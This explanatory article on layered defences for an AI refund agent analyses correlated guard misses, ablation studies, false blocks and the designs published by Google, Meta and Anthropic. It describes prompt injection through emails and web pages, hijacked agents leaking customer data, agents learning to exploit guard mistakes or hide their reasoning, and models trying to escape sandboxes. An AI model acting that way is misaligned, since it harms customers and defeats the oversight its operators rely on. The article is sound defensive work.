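If 5% of attacks get past every layer, about 50 in a thousand succeed, instead of the one expected if the layers failed independently. Adding more layers with the same blind spot doesn't stop those attacks. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that with enough independent safeguards, each failing 10% of the time, all would fail together only once in ten billion cases. Reaching that figure takes ten safeguards. If all ten shared the 5% blind spot, one attack in twenty would still get through.

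For two layers, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) uses an exact formula. If the layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When ρ = 0, this reduces to the product rule. When ρ is positive, the second layer still helps as long as it blocks some of what the first lets through.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the overlap between the layers of a defence on 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which a defence should block. One layer was a set of 174 coded patterns, and the others were language models that judged each action.

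| Pair of layers | Miss rate of each | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

By the formula above, the two judges' misses have a correlation of about 0.43. Yang also converts each result into the number of independent layers that would let through the same share. The two judges are equivalent to ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers, while the rules and the judge are equivalent to about two. Four judges together were equivalent to only 1.65 layers when Yang counted referring an action to a person as a miss.

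Yang didn't test attacks adapted to the defences, and most of the actions in the study came from the project that developed the coded rules. The rules weren't written for cloud systems, and they missed 52.9% of 87 dangerous actions there. On another team's set of risky commands, the rules and judges overlapped much more than in the main data, about halfway between independence and complete overlap. Yang therefore claims only to have found no correlation between rules and judges in the main data, not to have shown that they fail independently.

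### Why layers miss the same attacks

The most obvious cause is a shared base model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when related models write software, defend it and test it, all three can miss the same flaw because they share a blind spot. The shop would run this risk if it used one model to translate its rules into code, judge the agent's calls and invent April's attacks.

Using judges from different companies seems to help only a little. When Yang added a judge from DeepSeek, pairing it with another company's judge was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for two judges from the same company. One reason may be that some actions are hard for any language model to judge. Yang's estimates of how much of the overlap this explains ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

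Layers can also share an untrusted input. If the agent, the guard and the labeller that extracts facts all read the same email, one well-written paragraph in it can mislead all three.

A missing rule is harder to notice because every layer works as designed. The shop's coded rules, the guard's questions and the red team's checks come from the same list of forbidden outcomes. If nobody thought of a customer who claims that twelve kettles all arrived damaged, no layer checks for that claim. OpenAI's guide gives a similar example, in which an invoice-processing agent notices that a software subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The supplier and the amount are permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a new contract.

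*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) explains that nuclear engineers require independent layers of defence to guard against common-cause failures, in which several layers fail for the same reason. The same paper warns that AI systems fail in more varied ways than reactors do, so the principle is easier to adopt than the engineering methods behind it.

### Choosing layers that fail differently

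Yang advises choosing layers that work by different mechanisms and then measuring them together. For the refund agent, coded rules plus one guard model are a better start than two guard models. The shop can make the layers differ more by having the rules check the payment log while the guard model checks the email, and by asking someone who didn't write the rules to plan the attacks.

A trap is another kind of layer. *AgentShield* (2026) gives an agent fake tools and fake credentials that no legitimate task needs, and raises an alarm when the agent uses one. On commercial models it detected 90.7% to 100% of the attacks that succeeded, with no false alarms in 485 normal runs. Those normal runs all used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and a true false alarm rate of about 0.6% could still produce no alarms in that many runs. The shop could add a fake tool called `export_customers`. An agent hijacked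 to get the customer list might well try it, but the trap wouldn't catch the address in the reply, because the agent can put it there without a special tool.

To measure how well the layers work together, the shop can collect 200 dangerous calls from April's tests and check each one with every layer, even if an earlier layer has already blocked it. Suppose the guard misses 20 calls and a proposed second guard also misses 20. If they have 12 misses in common, the second guard catches only 8 of the calls the first one missed. If a new set of rules misses 40 calls but shares only 4 misses with the guard, it catches 16 of the guard's 20, so it is the better addition even though it misses twice as many calls on its own.

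### Removing one layer at a time

No study seems to have switched off training, rules, guard model and sandbox one by one in the same agent. Several studies have done something similar within a single defence. *PACE* (2026) used 1,167 cases to test all eight combinations of three layers: path confinement, a check on an action's permissions and effects, and a boundary around the action's execution. The attack success rates below are for injections placed in web addresses on WASP, one of the paper's benchmarks.

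| Layers switched on | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3% |
| Path confinement | 8.3% |
| Permission and effect check | 8.3% |
| Execution boundary | 0% |
| Path confinement and permission check | 0% |
| Path confinement and execution boundary | 0% |
| Permission check and execution boundary | 16.7% |
| All three | 0% |

Adding the permission check to the execution boundary appears to make the agent less safe, but the evidence is thin. All the rates are multiples of 8.3%, which suggests only about 12 cases, so the difference between 0% and 16.7% would be two attacks. Which layer looks most important also depends on the attacks in the test. On another benchmark, every combination with the permission check stopped all the attacks, and no combination without it did.

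In *VIGIL* (2026), removing the component that verifies actions raised attack success to 45.05%. Making the agent follow a single line of planning cut its utility under attack from 27.53% to 9.07%. Verification provides security and planning along several lines keeps the agent useful, so the planning component could have looked unnecessary in a test that measured only attacks. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* tested a label that warns the model about suspicious text from tools. Without the label, 95% of attacks succeeded, and with it the model refused all of them. The pairing of model and attack was chosen to show the largest effect, so this is close to a best case.

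Removing a layer can also give a misleading measure of what it contributes. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, examined 19 layered defences and found that 16 measured their parts by removing or isolating them. They then tested a gateway their own group had built, in which early stages send uncertain inputs to a classifier. On 25,000 prompts, switching the classifier off changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on how the gateway then handled the uncertain inputs. When they kept the classifier in place but fixed its verdict, they found that the verdict could change at most 152 decisions, all on attack prompts.

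The gateway blocked nearly all uncertain inputs regardless of the classifier's output, so even a much stronger classifier made hardly any difference. The shop can run the same check on its guard by making it return "allow" for every input in one test run and "block" for every input in another. If the outcomes barely differ, some other part of the system determines them, and a better guard would waste money.

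### How false blocks add up

Any single layer can block a call, so an attack must get past all of them to succeed, but each added layer can also block more harmless calls. If three layers each block 2% of harmless calls, together they block between 2% and 6%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. If the mistakes are independent, the figure is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%.

The refund agent makes about five calls for each email, so a harmless email faces about 15 checks. If each check has a 2% chance of wrongly blocking a call, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%. At 200 emails a day, about 52 cases would be interrupted. If each layer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of calls, which is auto mode's published rate, about 12 cases a day would be interrupted.

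Stricter settings add to the burden and may bring nothing in return. *AttriGuard* (2026) tested its filter against injections at three strengths.

| Strength | Attack success rate | Utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 12.17% | 76.47% |
| Default | 0% | 70.59% |
| Strong | 0% | 67.65% |

The step from weak to default stopped every attack in the test and lowered utility by about six points. The next step lowered utility by another three points without stopping any more attacks.

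False block rates can also be unstable. Yang had two sets of verdicts from Claude Sonnet, recorded as the same version. The model wrongly blocked 6 of 379 harmless actions in one set and 76 in the other, apparently because the requests reached it differently. A supplier's figure is therefore a poor substitute for a test in the shop's own system with all layers on.

### How each defence feeds the others

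One finding can improve several defences. After a tester discovers the leaked address in the reply, the shop adds the rule about whose orders the agent may look up. For the next training run, it assigns a safety cost of 1 to each attempt to look up a stranger's order. It also gives the guard a second question about replies and adds the email to the regression suite.

Once the agent is live, testers can use its logs to find cases they didn't invent. If the rule check blocks an unusual refund, the shop can replay the email that prompted it with different wording and see whether the other layers would have stopped the refund.

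This process can get stuck at human review. Anthropic reports that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than people could review the ones its monitors flagged. It froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, each of which had to be repaired and recertified before it could return. Reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left the faulty environments in training. The shop should get a second opinion before closing a red-team finding as harmless.

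The defences can also work against one another. Suppose the agent tries to pay forbidden refunds in 9% of tasks and the rule check blocks every one. If the shop calculates the safety cost from the payment log, the cost is zero. With the limit of 0.03 and the step size of 5 used earlier, the penalty weight then falls by 0.15 per round, and a weight of 1.25 reaches zero after nine rounds. Training then no longer penalises forbidden refunds, and nobody notices until the rule check has a fault. The shop can prevent this by calculating the cost from all the calls the agent proposes, including those the rule check blocks.

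Using the guard's verdicts as a cost creates a different problem, because the guard makes mistakes and training can teach the agent to exploit them. A coded rule about the price is exact, so the agent can avoid that cost only by obeying the rule. When Anthropic put a version of its new escape classifier into training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. The company also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which risks teaching a model to hide its reasoning. The shop should train on costs that it can compute from records and keep the guard out of training, so that the guard can still catch what training missed.

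### Three published designs

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's protection for an agent that browses the web for a user. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule for designing agents in general. Anthropic's August 2026 measures protect the outside world from the company's models during security tests.

| | Google | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
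| Main danger | Web pages that hijack the agent | Any injected instruction | A model that leaves its test environment |
| Main boundary | The websites the agent may read or act on | At most two of three risky properties per session | A sandbox without internet access |
| Who or what checks an action | A separate Gemini model, and the user for important steps | A person or another reliable check, if the agent needs all three properties | A classifier that runs before the tool call |
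| After a block | The agent replans, and can hand over to the user after repeated failures | The developer decides | The task ends and a person gets an alert |

Google uses a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, to check whether each action serves the user's goal. The critic receives only a description of the action, not the web page, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. The critic and the planner are both Gemini models and may share some weaknesses, but they receive different inputs. A second boundary divides websites into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. At first, Google built only a simpler version that tracks the second group. Google also trains its model on known attacks and measures attack success after each engineering change, but Parker doesn't publish the rates.

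Meta's three properties are processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate with outsiders. An agent that needs all three in one session must have supervision. The refund agent needs all three, because it reads strangers' emails, looks up orders, and sends payments and messages.

The shop could satisfy Meta's rule by splitting the work between two sessions. The first reads the email and fills in a form with an order number and a damage type from a fixed list. The second sees only the form and the order record, and decides on the refund. The form has no field that could hold an injected instruction, but it can still contain a false claim about a cracked lid. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes or a user who approves everything, and describes it as a supplement to least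 privilege.

The Rule of Two is the most useful of the three designs at the planning stage because it doesn't require an estimate of how well anything detects attacks. Its weakness is the exception for supervised agents. Meta accepts approval by a person or "another reliable means of validation", so the strength of the rule depends heavily on what counts as reliable. A coded check of the amount and card is plausibly reliable enough for a refund, but no comparable check exists for the wording of a reply.

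Anthropic's choice to end the task makes sense when a model is trying to break out of a sandbox, since another attempt could succeed. Ending the task every time would be a nuisance for a refund desk with 52 false blocks a day. The shop can use both responses. If the agent proposes a refund of $380 for a $38 kettle, the program returns the reason for the block and lets it try again, as in Chrome. If the agent tries to send customer records to a web address, the program stops the task and calls a member of staff.

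### Where to start

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents. Fifteen described making the agent less adaptable, for example by giving it a fixed sequence of steps. Fourteen checked its actions or results, often with a second model, and 11 filtered the data going in or out. Nine mentioned access control and seven mentioned human approval. In hour-long interviews at a single company, some teams may not have mentioned every control they used. Still, more developers mentioned checking an agent's work than restricting its access, though restricting access is the defence that works even when a model has been fooled.

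Twenty-two of the developers named engineering effort as a cost of these controls, and 12 worried about making the agent less useful. A small team should therefore begin with measures that take little effort and don't depend on anybody's judgement. If it rents its model, this order is sensible:

1. List the forbidden outcomes, trace the paths that lead to them, and mark which defence covers each path.
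2. Cut the permissions. The order database becomes read-only, and the payment key gets a daily limit.
3. Put `run_code` in a sandbox without a network, and start logging every call the agent proposes.
4. Write coded rules for amounts, cards, recipients and the orders the agent may look up.
5. Attack the whole system, with two or three candidate models if possible, and repair what fails.
6. Add a guard model where the rules can't decide, and staff approval for what nobody can undo.
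7. Release the agent in stages, and turn the logs into new tests.

The first four steps take ordinary programming and should come before the red-team test, to avoid paying experts to find basic faults such as a payment key with no limit. The guard comes after the test, because the test shows what the guard needs to check.

A team that can train its model should do the same first five steps and then train. Training needs the rules because they supply the costs, and the sandbox because an untrained agent will attempt thousands of tasks and get many of them wrong. The red-team results provide hostile examples and a baseline. After training, the team attacks the agent again with new methods and only then adjusts the guard, because the trained agent will make different mistakes. The refund shop trained in March and would have benefited from working on its permissions and rules in February.

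### Whether a weak layer is worth keeping

The objection to layering is that weak layers cost money, block honest customers and falsely reassure managers, who multiply 10% miss rates together as if the layers failed independently. Yang's results partly support this objection. An extra pack of rules for cloud systems lowered the coded layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it did not improve the combined defence, because the judges had already stopped every relevant action it newly caught.

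A list of only 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of dangerous actions when used alone, caught a few that three judges had all missed. Yang repeated this comparison with each of the four possible sets of three judges. In total, the short list added 9 catches, a fourth judge added 22 and the full set of coded rules added 86. If referring an action to a person counts as a catch, the totals fall to 2, 21 and 31, so the advantage of the rules depends partly on whether anyone reads the referrals. With either way of counting, a layer's accuracy when used alone was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers.

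The shop will find little help in the research literature when choosing between defences. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari counted 3.9 papers on attacks for each paper on defences, and the only results for most defences come from their own developers. The shop has to work out what each layer catches that the others miss, and how many false blocks and how much delay and maintenance it adds. If the guard has stopped nothing in three months that the rules would have let through, fails to catch the test cases staff plant for it, and has held up 40 deserved refunds, the shop should narrow the guard's task or switch it off.

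An attacker who studies the system will look for attacks that every layer misses, so measured overlaps between the layers are then of little use for predicting whether he will succeed. This is the best reason to treat harms differently. A leaked customer address can't be taken back, so the shop needs several layers to protect it. At least one should work without recognising the attack, such as a database account that can't read other customers' orders during the task. For a $38 refund, a price rule and a daily limit are enough, and a third layer could easily cost more than the refunds it would prevent.
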